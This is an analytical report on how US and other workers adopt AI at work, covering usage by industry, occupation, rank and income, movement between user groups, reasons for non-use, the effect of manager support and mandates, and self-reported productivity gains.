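In August 2026, Gallup found that 44% of technology employees used AI every day, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. Daily use was between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. Kemp reported the figures for the end of 2025.

| Industry | Total use, Q4 2025 | Daily use, Q4 2025 | Daily use, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 31% | 44% |
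| Finance | 64% | – | 29% |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | – | 8% to 17% |
| Professional services | 62% | 16% | 24% |
| K-12 education | 56% | – | 8% to 17% |
| Retail | 33% | 10% | 8% to 17% |

Colleges and universities had almost the same total use as finance, but far fewer of their employees seem to use AI daily. Total use can therefore hide differences between industries in how often employees use AI.

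The gaps between industries are widening. Daily use in technology rose by 13 percentage points in the nine months to August, compared with four points nationally. In retail, daily use can't have risen by more than seven points. Total use was also diverging in late 2025. In a single quarter, it rose by six points in finance and five in professional services but did not rise in retail.

Makridis gives figures for more kinds of work, up to the first quarter of 2026. In hospitality, travel and food, about 15% of workers used AI frequently, barely changed from mid-2025. Health care was unusual because its share of frequent users was in the high 20s, about the national average, but only around 17% of its workers were occasional users. Perhaps some health workers have a regular use for AI, such as writing up notes, and the rest have little reason to try it.

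The differences between occupations are just as large:

| Occupation | Frequent use, Q1 2026 | Occasional use, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | About 57% | About 24% |
| Business and finance | About 44% | About 30% |
| Science, arts and media, education, law | 28% to 35% | 26% to 31% |
| Office and administrative work | Low 20s | Not much different |
| Personal care, transport | Below 15% | High single digits |

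Nearly all office and administrative workers have a desk and a computer, but they are less likely than the average worker to use AI frequently. So the kind of work people do at a desk must matter too. A receptionist who answers phones and books appointments has less use for a chatbot than a consultant who writes reports all day.

Makridis tested the link between tasks and AI use more formally, with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The ratings estimate how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up. In 2023 the more exposed occupations already had some scope to use AI more, and since then they have pulled further ahead. For each standard deviation of exposure, frequent use rose by about seven percentage points more between 2023 and early 2026. (If the ratings follow a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above the average is more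 exposed than about five in six others.)

A second measure, which counts only tasks where the model would need extra software, gave a less certain estimate of about five points. Makridis calls the first measure "displacement" exposure and the second "augmentation" exposure. Both are based on ratings of whether AI can make a task faster, and a faster task can mean fewer workers or more output from the same ones. The data therefore don't establish Makridis's suggestion that workers adopt AI fastest where it can replace what they do. The gap between seven and five points may also be due to chance.

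Small differences between occupations generally deserve little weight. Makridis included any occupation with at least 300 respondents per survey. For a group of 300, with frequent use of 15% and the usual loss of precision from weighting, the margin of error is about six points. The modest fall in frequent use that Makridis found among personal care workers could easily be noise, though the gap between them and programmers is too large to be noise.

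### Remote-capable jobs, rank and income

Whether a job can be done from home is a rough guide to whether it is desk work. At the end of 2025, 66% of employees in remote-capable jobs were total users of AI, compared with 32% of other employees. In the second quarter of 2023, the figures were 28% and 15%, so the gap grew from 13 points to 34.

The gap in frequent use has also grown, and so have the gaps by rank and household income. The figures by rank come from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*.

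| Frequent use | 2023 | Latest | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable jobs | 13% | 40% (Q4 2025) | |
| Other jobs | 8% | 17% (Q4 2025) | 23 points |
| Leaders | 17% | 51% (Q2 2026) | |
| Managers | 15% | 36% (Q2 2026) | |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 26% (Q2 2026) | 25 points below leaders |
| Household income of $180,000 or more | Around 10% | About 46% (Q1 2026) | |
| Household income below $48,000 | Around 10% | About 19% (Q1 2026) | 27 points |

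Frequent AI use has nearly tripled since 2023 among both leaders and individual contributors, who are employees responsible only for their own work. Leaders are still about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently, so the gap between them has widened from eight to 25 percentage points but hardly at all as a ratio. The gaps by income and by whether a job can be done remotely have widened on both measures.

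Kemp suggests that leaders use AI more partly because more of them have office-based jobs. That is surely part of the explanation, but not all of it. At the end of 2025, 44% of leaders were frequent users, compared with an average of 40% for remote-capable jobs. Even if every leader had a remote-capable job, job type alone would account for a rate of only 40%.

If 80% of leaders and 37% of individual contributors had remote-capable jobs, and both groups used AI at the average rate for each type of job, 35% of leaders and 26% of individual contributors would be frequent users. The actual figures were 44% and 23%. Remote capability would then explain about ten points of the 21-point gap, though these assumptions are only a guess.

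The other half might still come from the kind of work leaders do, because remote-capable jobs range from call-center agent to executive. Makridis's figures for project managers are consistent with this. In 2023 about 11% of project managers used AI frequently, compared with 13% of supervisors. By the end of 2025 the shares were in the mid-30s for project managers and around 30% for supervisors. Seniority itself doesn't obviously explain why project managers overtook people whose main job is supervising staff, but their work might, since it involves plenty of text in plans, schedules and progress reports.

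The income gap in AI use is almost entirely a gap in frequent use, since occasional use varies much less with income. About 19% of workers with incomes below $48,000 use AI frequently, as do 20% of those between $48,000 and $90,000. The share rises to around 26%, 33% and 46% in the three higher brackets. In the top bracket, it was 34% in the second quarter of 2025 and rose about 12 points over the next three quarters.

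These brackets measure household income, so a part-time shop assistant married to a surgeon belongs in the top one. Grouping workers by their own pay would probably show a wider gap. Makridis doesn't adjust the income figures for occupation, so they can't show whether a well-paid accountant uses AI more than a badly paid one.

A separate analysis in the same paper compares workers who are alike on several personal characteristics. College graduates were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than people who never went to college, depending on which other factors Makridis included. Full-time workers were 5 to 8 points more likely than part-timers, and men 2 to 3 points more likely than women. The likelihood fell by about 2 points with each decade of age. White workers were 3 to 4 points less likely to use AI frequently than otherwise similar workers.

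Without information on the employer's AI plans, these analyses explain only 6% or 7% of the variation in who uses AI frequently. Such figures are usually low for a yes-or-no outcome, but two workers of the same age, sex and education can differ a lot in how often they use AI.

AI users are also more likely to already hold quality jobs, Jones (2026) reported in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*. The finding comes from a two-year study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups. Chalfant (2026) covered the same study in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* and noted that the benefits of AI have gone mainly to people likely to hold upper-level positions. In the study, 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% hadn't used it at work. Those levels are closer to Gallup's workforce results from the winter than to those from August, so the interviews may have taken place several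 months before the release.

AI use probably didn't get workers from rich households their good jobs. In 2023, workers from rich and poor households used AI frequently at similar rates, and the gap opened later. AI may have advanced a few careers, but far too few to change the figures for a whole income bracket.

### Following the same workers

Gallup's national figures show the share of workers using AI at the time of each survey. A rise from 46% to 53% could mean that seven in every hundred workers started using AI and nobody stopped, or that 20 started and 13 stopped. Telling these apart requires following the same people from one survey to the next.

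Makridis used 46,067 pairs of consecutive survey answers. The table shows which group people started in and which they were in the next time they answered. Non-users here include people who use AI once a year or less.

| Group in one survey | Non-users in the next | Occasional users in the next | Frequent users in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Occasional users | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
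| Frequent users | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

About three-quarters of non-users were still non-users at the next survey, and a slightly higher share of frequent users were still frequent users. Nearly half of occasional users had changed groups, and more of them had moved up to frequent use than had stopped.

Workers started using AI in 13.5% of all the pairs and stopped in 5.5%. Among workers who answered at least twice, 43% changed groups at some point. Some of them had only answered inconsistently, so the table overstates how much workers moved between groups.

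### Where constant rates would lead

To see what these rates imply, we can apply the table once to 100 workers who match Gallup's February 2026 results: 50 non-users, 22 occasional users and 28 frequent users.

- Of the 50 non-users, about 38 stay as they are, eight become occasional users and four become frequent users.
- Of the 22 occasional users, 12 stay, six become frequent users and four stop.
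- Of the 28 frequent users, 22 stay, four become occasional users and two stop.

That leaves 44 non-users (38 + 4 + 2), 24 occasional users (8 + 12 + 4) and 32 frequent users (4 + 6 + 22). Applying the same rates repeatedly changes the groups less each time, until they settle at roughly 31% non-users, 26% occasional users and 43% frequent users.

At that point people still change groups, but each group stays the same size. Of every 100 workers, about 7.6 start using AI each time (24.6% of the 31 non-users) and about 7.6 stop (17.5% of the 26 occasional users and 7.1% of the 43 frequent users). The groups end up at these sizes whatever the starting mix.

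| | Never | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Gallup, February 2026) | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Constant rates, one survey later | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Constant rates, two surveys later | 39% | 25% | 35% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| Constant rates, long run | 31% | 26% | 43% |

At constant rates, total use would have been about 61% by August. Gallup found 53%, so this calculation does not work as a forecast.

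The main problem is that the table mixes the yearly gaps between Gallup's early AI surveys with the quarterly gaps since spring 2025. Someone who started using AI between May 2023 and May 2024 counts as one change, as does someone who started between August and November 2025. People are far more likely to start within a year than within three months, so the pooled rates are too high for a single quarter. Workers who skipped a survey would add more long gaps. In the pooled data, starts exceeded stops by eight percentage points per pair of answers, but total use nationally has never risen by more than five points from one quarter to the next.

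The calculation also treats everyone in a group alike. It gives a roofer who has never used AI the same chance of starting as an accountant who stopped using it last month. The people most open to AI tend to start first, leaving those who are less likely to start, so growth would slow sooner than the constant rates imply. Better tools or pressure from employers could have the opposite effect, so the share of non-users could also fall below 31%.

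### Does the growth now come from heavier use?

Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 has come mainly from occasional users becoming frequent users rather than from new adopters, and that experimentation with AI had largely reached its limit by mid-2025. The evidence is that occasional use has stayed near 20% since then while frequent use has kept rising, and that occasional users are the most likely to become frequent users.

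Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of non-users in Gallup's national data fell from 54% to 47%. Frequent use rose by six points, while occasional use barely moved, from 20% to 21%. But the people in the occasional group may have changed even though its size did not change much. If frequent use had grown only because occasional users moved up, occasional use would have dropped to about 14%. New users must have replaced the occasional users who moved up, or gone straight to frequent use themselves.

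The paper's own figures lead to the same conclusion. Total use in Makridis's sample rose by 11.1 points in the year to the spring of 2025, from 28.1% to 39.2%. In the next three quarters, when experimentation had supposedly ended, it rose slightly faster, by another 9.5 points to 48.7%. Frequent use accounts for 8.4 of those 9.5 points, but the people who drove the increase in total use had all been non-users by Makridis's definition or were new to the sample.

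The paper seems to have reached the wrong conclusion partly because it compares rates without allowing for the size of each group. An occasional user is more than three times as likely as a non-user to be a frequent user in the next survey (27.9% against 8.4%), but there are more than twice as many non-users. In the example of 100 workers, six of the ten new frequent users had been occasional users and four had been non-users, so occasional users are the larger source, but new users still matter.

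The second is the change from yearly to quarterly surveys. Makridis reports that about one in five occasional users moved up to frequent use by 2024 and one in three by the second quarter of 2025, before the rate eased to around one in four by early 2026. The first two figures mostly cover a year, while the last mostly covers three months. If a third of occasional users move up over a year at an even pace, and none move back, about 10% move up each quarter. One in four per quarter would be much faster, so the rate may have risen by early 2026.

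The same applies to non-users. Makridis infers from the fairly stable rate at which they started using AI that the supply of new adopters had leveled off. But if the rate per survey stayed the same when surveys went from yearly to quarterly, non-users were starting faster. Inconsistent answers make this less certain, because they produce about as many false changes over three months as over a year. Even so, a steady rate per survey isn't evidence that the supply of new adopters had leveled off.

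The claim fits one quarter well. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, frequent use in Makridis's sample rose by 2.7 points and occasional use fell by 1.9, so total use grew by less than a point. Those were the latest data when the paper's first version came out in January 2026. In Gallup's February survey, total use in the paper's data rose by almost five points. The April update includes this increase but keeps the conclusion.

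Heavier use also fits the data from the technology industry, where total use barely rose in the last quarter of 2025 but frequent use rose from 50% to 57%. By contrast, two-thirds of retail workers still didn't use AI at that time. Makridis found that both occasional and frequent use grew in retail and sales between mid-2025 and the following winter.

Heavier use also matters across the whole workforce. Frequent use rose six percentage points between late 2025 and August 2026, and daily use accounts for four of them. Most new users will add little to the total work done with AI until they use it more than a few times a year. According to Nordqvist, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026, a figure from the quarterly survey by Bick and colleagues. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about 14% of their work time using it, or five and a half hours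 of a 40-hour week.

That survey also suggests that new users were still arriving, since the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose by 4.5 points in the six months to May. Neither survey can show that all of them had never used AI before. Some may have gone from using it once a year to a few times a year, which is enough for Gallup to count them as users. Others will have been graduates who used chatbots throughout college and then started their first job.

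AI may be gaining new users more slowly. Gallup's figure for total use rose four points between November 2025 and February 2026, but only three in the following six months. Frequent use rose four points in those six months, so occasional use fell one point. If that continues, Makridis's description could become accurate about a year after it first appeared in the paper.

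## Why do some workers use the AI they are given while others do not?

The main reasons workers give for not using the AI tools their employer provides are that they prefer their current way of working, worry about data, object to AI on ethical grounds, or see no use for it in their job. Workers use AI much more often when their managers support it. Managers probably cause some of that difference, but Gallup's data can't show how much.

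### The holdouts

In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees and asked those who rarely or never used AI for their reasons. Kemp reported the answers from those whose organizations make AI tools available. The percentages total well over 100, so people could evidently give more than one reason.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
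| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |

Privacy worries are almost as common among people who use AI now and then as among those who never do, so they probably don't stop many people from trying it. The two groups differ much more in their views of AI's ethics and usefulness. Kemp doesn't say what the ethical objections are. An employer could do something about a worker's fear that AI will cost colleagues their jobs, but not much about an objection to how AI companies gathered their training data.

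Only a small share of workers are given AI and don't use it. In February, about 41% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, and Makridis's figures for the previous quarter suggest that roughly a fifth of people in such organizations don't use it. These non-users would make up about 8% of all employees, or one in six of those who don't use AI at work. Most other non-users work for employers that, as far as they know, offer no AI tools.

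The survey would then have reached about 1,850 holdouts, if Gallup asked them all the question. With the usual loss of precision from weighting, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, which is too wide to rank the top three reasons.

The ranking of reasons for not using AI also depends on how Gallup asks. An earlier survey asked non-users for only their main reason. Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* reports that 44% didn't believe AI could help with their work, while only 11% said they didn't want to change how they work. Another 16% had no access to AI tools, 10% didn't know how to use them and 8% felt unsafe using them.

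Many people agree that habit is a reason they don't use AI, but few call it the main reason. Someone who sees no use for AI will also prefer to keep working as before. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier survey included people without access to AI, but seeing no use for it still looks like a bigger obstacle than habit.

Some of these people are surely right about their own jobs. A roofer, for example, may have little use for a company chatbot. But some workers don't use AI even when it suits their work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service agents. Of those who got it, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. The agents had much the same job and the same tool, so differences between occupations can't explain the variation. They used the assistant less when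 they were handling more chats at once, perhaps because busy agents have no time to try something new.

Opinions about usefulness can also change with experience. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) followed scientific and administrative staff who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. The scientists had reservations at first but became markedly more positive, especially about productivity. The study attributed this mainly to people learning where Copilot helped them, since the software hadn't improved much. Workers who have never tried the tools can't learn this way.

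Providing AI doesn't remove the differences in use by rank. Where employers provide it, 67% of leaders use it frequently, compared with 46% of individual contributors. This 21-point gap is the same as the gap among all employees at the end of 2025.

### Manager support

Makridis compared employees in AI-adopting organizations according to whether their managers supported the use of AI.

| | Frequent use, high support | Frequent use, low support | Total use, high support | Total use, low support |
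|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 65% | 37% | 88% | 78% |
| Private sector | 80% | 44% | 94% | 76% |

Support affects how often people use AI more than whether they use it at all. More than three-quarters of government employees with little support still use AI at least a few times a year.

The label "low support" is probably misleading. Gallup usually compares workers who strongly agree that their manager actively supports AI use with everyone else. If Makridis did the same, the low-support group includes workers who agree, but not strongly, that their manager supports it.

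Makridis calls the pattern more pronounced in the private sector, where the gap in frequent use is 36 points, compared with 28 in government. That eight-point difference could be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 8.5 points, even with the larger sample sizes assumed earlier for the two sectors and with 30% of workers in each reporting high support. The 28-point gap within government is far too large to be due to chance.

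Makridis also suggests that stronger guidance from managers could turn government's many occasional users into frequent ones. It might, but it probably wouldn't raise government to the level of private companies, because public employees with high support are still 15 points behind private employees with high support.

In the February survey, Kemp found similar gaps for other conditions at work:

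| Statement | Frequent use among those who strongly agree | Frequent use among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports AI use | 78% | 44% |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

On its tracking page, Gallup calls manager support "the strongest driver" of widespread adoption, but in this table, fit with existing systems matters almost as much (33 points versus 34).

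The figures for fit don't match the overall rate of use, though. Only 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors in these organizations use AI frequently, so the average is probably close to 50%. Two groups at 55% and 88% can't average 50%, so many non-users must have skipped the question about fit or never received it. This is plausible, because it's hard to judge how well a tool fits your work if you have never used it.

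In May 2026, only 36% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of it, up from 28% in the earlier survey.

### Who has a clear AI strategy?

Makridis reported in March that 37% of public-sector employees and 53% of private-sector employees said their organization had a clear AI strategy. But the figure for all employees on Gallup's tracking page is only 26% for August 2026. Tech.co's *Poll* also gives 26% for November 2025, the same quarter as the figures by sector, so a later decline can't explain the gap. An average of 37% and 53% can't be 26%, so the percentages must describe different groups of people or different answers.

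The March release doesn't state which employees its figure covers. Most likely it covers only those in AI-adopting organizations, like the figures on manager support beside it. About 38% of employees worked in such organizations. If half of them reported a clear strategy, they would make up 19% of all employees. The other seven points would have to come from employees elsewhere, for example at a company that had announced its plans but not yet bought any tools.

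Another possibility is that the 26% counts only workers who answered "strongly agree." Gallup's *AI Adoption*, a page that advertises its consulting, says that 25% of workers "strongly agree" that their organization has communicated a clear plan. Makridis's working paper describes the same question as yes-or-no. Either way, we can compare 37% with 53%, but we can't compare either figure with 26%.

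The share of US workers who saw a clear AI strategy rose from 15% in mid-2024 to 26% in November 2025. It has hardly moved since, although frequent AI use rose by six percentage points over the following nine months.

### Makridis's model

In the working paper, Makridis sets out a simple theory of how managers affect AI use. Each worker decides what share of tasks to do with AI. More use brings more benefit, but each extension to new tasks takes effort and carries some risk of embarrassing mistakes. The worker stops at the point where the benefit of using AI for one more task equals the cost:

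B(E, S) = MC(a, θ)

The benefit per task (B) depends on the employer's investment in training, software and reorganized work (E) and on how clearly managers explain what AI is for (S). The marginal cost (MC) is the extra cost of using AI for slightly more of the job. It rises with the share of tasks already done with AI (a) and falls as people feel safer experimenting (θ).

Suppose AI saves a worker 12 minutes on each task. Learning to use it takes 4 minutes for the easiest task, and the learning time rises by another 4 minutes with each further tenth of the job. The worker will use AI for 20% of the work, because beyond that point learning to use it takes longer than the 12 minutes it saves.

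If clearer guidance raises the saving to 16 minutes, the share rises to 30%. If instead the manager is relaxed about early mistakes, so that the cost grows only half as fast, the share rises to 40%. A worker who would save only 3 minutes a task never starts using AI.

Most of Gallup's reasons for non-use fit the idea that workers weigh the benefits of AI against the drawbacks of changing how they work. People who think AI can't help them see little benefit, and people who like their present routine see a large drawback in changing it. Ethical opposition fits less well, because clear instructions and a patient manager might not reduce it at all.

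The model is weak here mainly because it treats all workers in a firm as identical. It can explain why one company uses more AI than another, but not why two people with the same manager make different choices, as Alibaba's agents did.

### The 27-point difference

Makridis used a regression to compare otherwise similar workers and found that those who reported a clear AI strategy were 26.8 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. The regression adjusted for age, sex, race, education, family situation, full-time and remote work, and survey date. It also adjusted for six opinions about the workplace, such as whether workers felt respected and had received useful feedback.

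The standard error is 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 29 points. Five of the six workplace opinions made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for strategy. The exception was trust in leadership, where a one-standard-deviation increase went with only 1.6 points more frequent use.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but unequal access to AI might explain much of it, because the regression doesn't adjust for whether the employer has introduced AI. Most people who report an AI strategy work in places that have AI tools, but many of the others don't.

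Access to AI could explain roughly two-thirds of the 27-point difference in frequent use between employees who report a clear AI strategy and those who don't. Take 100 employees at the end of 2025, of whom 38 have an employer with AI. Suppose 19 of those 38 report a clear strategy, as do seven of the other 62. About half of people in AI-adopting organizations use AI frequently, which leaves a rate of about 11% for everyone else. If strategy had no effect, about 40% of the people reporting one would still be frequent users, compared with 21% of the rest, a gap of 19 points.

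Buying the tools could fairly be counted as part of the strategy, but then the tools rather than the clarity of the plan may be raising use.

People who use AI may also be more likely to notice a strategy. In a hypothetical company of 100 people, management emails the same AI plan to everybody. Half of the staff are frequent users, and 40 of those 50 remember the plan, compared with 25 of the other 50. Among the people who report a strategy, 62% are then frequent users, compared with 29% of those who don't, a 33-point gap even though everybody received the same email.

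Makridis found that college graduates were about 10 points more likely than people who never went to college to report a clear strategy, and that full-time workers were 5 to 9 points more likely than part-timers. Makridis acknowledges that these answers reflect the worker's position as well as the organization.

Staff may also influence their managers. If half of a team already uses ChatGPT, their manager has good reason to support it, and the company has good reason to write a plan. Some employers also have more work that suits AI. A software company is more likely than a restaurant chain to have both an AI strategy and staff who use AI every day, and the main regression doesn't adjust for occupation or industry.

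Even if the whole effect were real, it would explain little of the national rise. The share of employees reporting a clear strategy grew by 11 points between mid-2024 and November 2025. Multiplying that by 0.27 gives a rise of three points in frequent use, compared with an actual rise of 14. The effect would explain none of the rise since November 2025.

### Gallup's interest in the answer

Makridis acknowledges most of these limits, calling the adoption regression descriptive and noting that nobody randomly assigned either AI use or working conditions. Makridis also warns that organizations may announce a strategy in response to rising adoption. The analysis of engagement and burnout follows the same people over time, which removes fixed differences between them. The adoption regression only compares different people, although the same panel could show whether workers start using AI more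 after their employer announces a plan.

The language is stronger in the paper's introduction, which says that organizational conditions and managers substantially drive the spread of AI, and on Gallup's tracking page, which tells organizations that want more AI use to start by equipping their managers.

Gallup follows its advice on manager support with an offer of its services, and its consulting page offers to increase AI adoption through "manager enablement". Gallup also owns the data and employs Makridis, who is affiliated with several universities too.

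Gallup's commercial interest matters more for what it chooses to emphasize, and does not make its survey numbers wrong. Employers would have much less reason to hire a management consultant if Gallup found that AI use depends mostly on the type of job.

### Evidence from outside Gallup

The best independent evidence comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Among otherwise similar workers in the same occupation, 83% had used a chatbot for work if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% if it didn't. Daily use was 21% with encouragement and 8% without.

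Humlum and Vestergaard tested several of the explanations that weaken Gallup's results. Their result held after they adjusted for workers' tasks within each occupation and for the firm's age, size and productivity. It also held when they used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy, so users being quicker to notice encouragement can't be the whole explanation.

Similar firms often took quite different approaches to encouraging AI use. Firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. This makes it less likely that encouragement is just a sign of some other advantage, such as a company's size or productivity.

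But the study didn't randomly assign encouragement, so enthusiastic workers could still have persuaded their employers to encourage chatbot use. It also counts anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work, so its 83% isn't comparable to Gallup's figure for frequent use.

Encouragement may also help explain differences between countries. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?*, American workers use AI more than workers in the six European countries it examined. In five of them, workforce make-up and employer encouragement together account for more than 95% of the gap. This statistical result doesn't prove that more encouragement would close the gap.

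One good reason to think employers shouldn't matter so much is that workers can get cheap, simple AI tools for themselves, as *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, points out. Many Americans do. If four-fifths of people in AI-adopting organizations use AI, then about a third of all users in February worked for employers that, as far as they knew, hadn't introduced it.

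The role of training is less clear. In Denmark, courses were particularly effective at raising AI use, and they narrowed the gap between men and women from about 12 points to under four. But *Beyond Training* (2025), another study of Copilot, found that workers strongly preferred to learn by trying things out and from each other. Citing a National Bureau of Economic Research study, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen reported that 47% of workers with no AI training used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if it didn't. Encouraged workers may differ from the rest in other ways, so encouragement didn't necessarily cause the 37-point gap.

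### Experiments and a mandate

Experiments can separate these explanations, but few have tested what managers do. In a study cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, Dillon and colleagues offered Copilot to randomly chosen workers. The study covered 66 firms, according to Sadun's *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI*. A worker's firm was one of the main influences on whether they took up the offer. Because the workers were chosen at random, the result can't be explained by keen workers seeking Copilot out. This is good evidence that the workplace matters, but the firms differed in many ways besides their managers.

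Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company's internal AI assistant, which about 5,000 employees could use from March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required each of these employees to make at least 200 queries a month. It gave a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

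Another 31.2% of employees tried the assistant in April and 9.1% more in May. The rule applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, but it's hard to think of anything else that would triple the number of users in a month. About 45% still hadn't tried it by the end of May.

Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% were repeated, personal or off-task. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and use surged toward the end of the month.

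The company later lowered the target to 100, and its branches switched at different times, so the researchers could compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and work-related use barely changed.

An employer can raise AI use quickly by demanding it, but some of the increase will be for show. An American worker with a quota for AI use could truthfully tell Gallup that they use it a few times a week, even if they get almost nothing out of it.

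Other trials should show more about the effect of support. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered plan to divide about 10,000 employees of a large European bank into four groups that receive training, email reminders, both or neither. One aim is to find out what works for people who have access to AI but don't use it routinely. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption* (Berndt, 2026) describes a plan to offer incentives to engineering teams and encourage their managers to support experimentation. If the same teams get both, the trial can't separate the two effects.

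*Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* is the closest test of everyday support. It is a trial at a bank with 80 branches, 40 of which receive an AI tool in the first phase. Some of those 40 also get a designated colleague who helps others use the tool and solves problems, while the rest get only the tool and training. The trial began in September 2026 and runs until the end of 2027.

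## What do workers use AI for, and does it make them more productive?

Workers mostly use AI to write, look things up and solve everyday problems. About two-thirds of employees in organizations that have adopted AI say it makes them more productive. The time saved is modest, averaging a little under an hour a week per person across the whole workforce. A small minority of workers account for most of the savings, which helps explain why most executives have seen no change in their company's productivity.

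### Writing, searching and coding

In May 2026 Gallup asked AI users what they used it for at work, and whether it had a positive effect on their productivity. Kemp reported these results:

| Use | Share of AI users | Share of these who see a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |
| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | – |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 75% |
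| Presentations | 17% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |

These are percentages of AI users, who made up 52% of employees at the time. About 27% of all employees therefore used AI for writing and about 8% for coding.

For each purpose on Gallup's list, frequent users were more likely than infrequent users to use AI. The relative gaps were widest for technical work. Among frequent users, 22% used AI for help with coding and 21% for automation, compared with 8% of infrequent users for each. Frequent users also outnumber infrequent ones, so they make up about four in five of the people who use AI for coding.

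These habits seem fairly stable. When Gallup asked in 2025 which types of tool people used, more than six in ten users named chatbots, 36% named writing tools and 14% named coding assistants. Coding assistants were again more popular with frequent users than with others, by the same 22% to 8%. Most of the small rise in coding since then could come from frequent users making up a larger share of all users.

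Other comparisons over time are less reliable. The Decoder published Gallup's list of uses for the third quarter of 2025, in which 42% of AI users consolidated information, 41% generated ideas and 34% automated tasks. The automation figure was only 16% in 2026, but Gallup had changed the options, so the drop may not reflect a real decline. "Automation or process automation" sounds technical, and someone who has a chatbot tidy up a list each week might not choose it.

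Gallup's categories also describe activities more than the work those activities are for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. They pooled four surveys of about 13,900 workers in total, run between August 2025 and May 2026. Rates of AI use were highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61%) and preparing research reports (61%). For some tasks, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, nobody reported using it.

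The difference between an activity and a task matters when researchers classify AI use. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in an OpenAI dataset fell under editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists editing as a task. Most people edit as part of another task, such as drafting a contract. The 51% in Gallup's survey who use AI for writing must likewise be using it for many different tasks.

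Bick and colleagues describe current use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70% among the workers who did it. The task explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. The task and the worker's identity together explained 44%, so some people use AI across much of their job while others doing similar work barely use it.

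### What workers say about their productivity

On its tracking page, Gallup reports that 65% of employees in AI-adopting organizations said in May that AI had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, including 17% who called it extremely positive. The 65% is a share of all employees in those organizations, including those who don't use AI. The total was the same in February, and Kemp reported that fewer than one in ten saw a negative effect.

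Only 14% strongly agreed in May that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organization. Gallup contrasts this with the 65% who reported a positive effect on productivity and concludes that AI mostly improves existing routines. That may well be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 65% includes people who chose "somewhat positive", while the 14% includes only those who chose the strongest answer. Only 17% chose the strongest answer about productivity.

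Gallup reports that employees with strong manager support are 8.7 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI has transformed work. If 36% of employees have that support and 14% of all employees strongly agree, the rates are about 32% with support and 4% without it. Roughly two-thirds of employees with supportive managers therefore don't strongly agree. Part of the ratio may also come from how people fill in questionnaires, because someone who readily ticks "strongly agree" for one question is likely to do so for the next.

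Reported gains vary by rank and occupation. Among AI users in February, 21% of leaders said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of individual contributors. Health care workers and people in technical and professional roles were the most positive. Workers in service and office support roles more often reported little effect or a negative one.

The ratings by task are probably less informative than they look. A person who uses AI for seven purposes counts toward all seven ratings, so people with many uses carry extra weight in every row of the table. Coding also attracts frequent users, who tend to report larger gains. The 12-point gap between coding and search is too large to be due to chance in a survey of Gallup's usual size, but it doesn't prove that a given worker would gain more by switching from search to coding.

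### Why more uses may not cause bigger gains

The more ways people use AI, the more likely they are to say it helps. Kemp found that 45% of employees with one or two uses reported a positive effect on productivity, compared with 90% of those with seven or more. This alone doesn't show that an employer should get everyone to seven uses.

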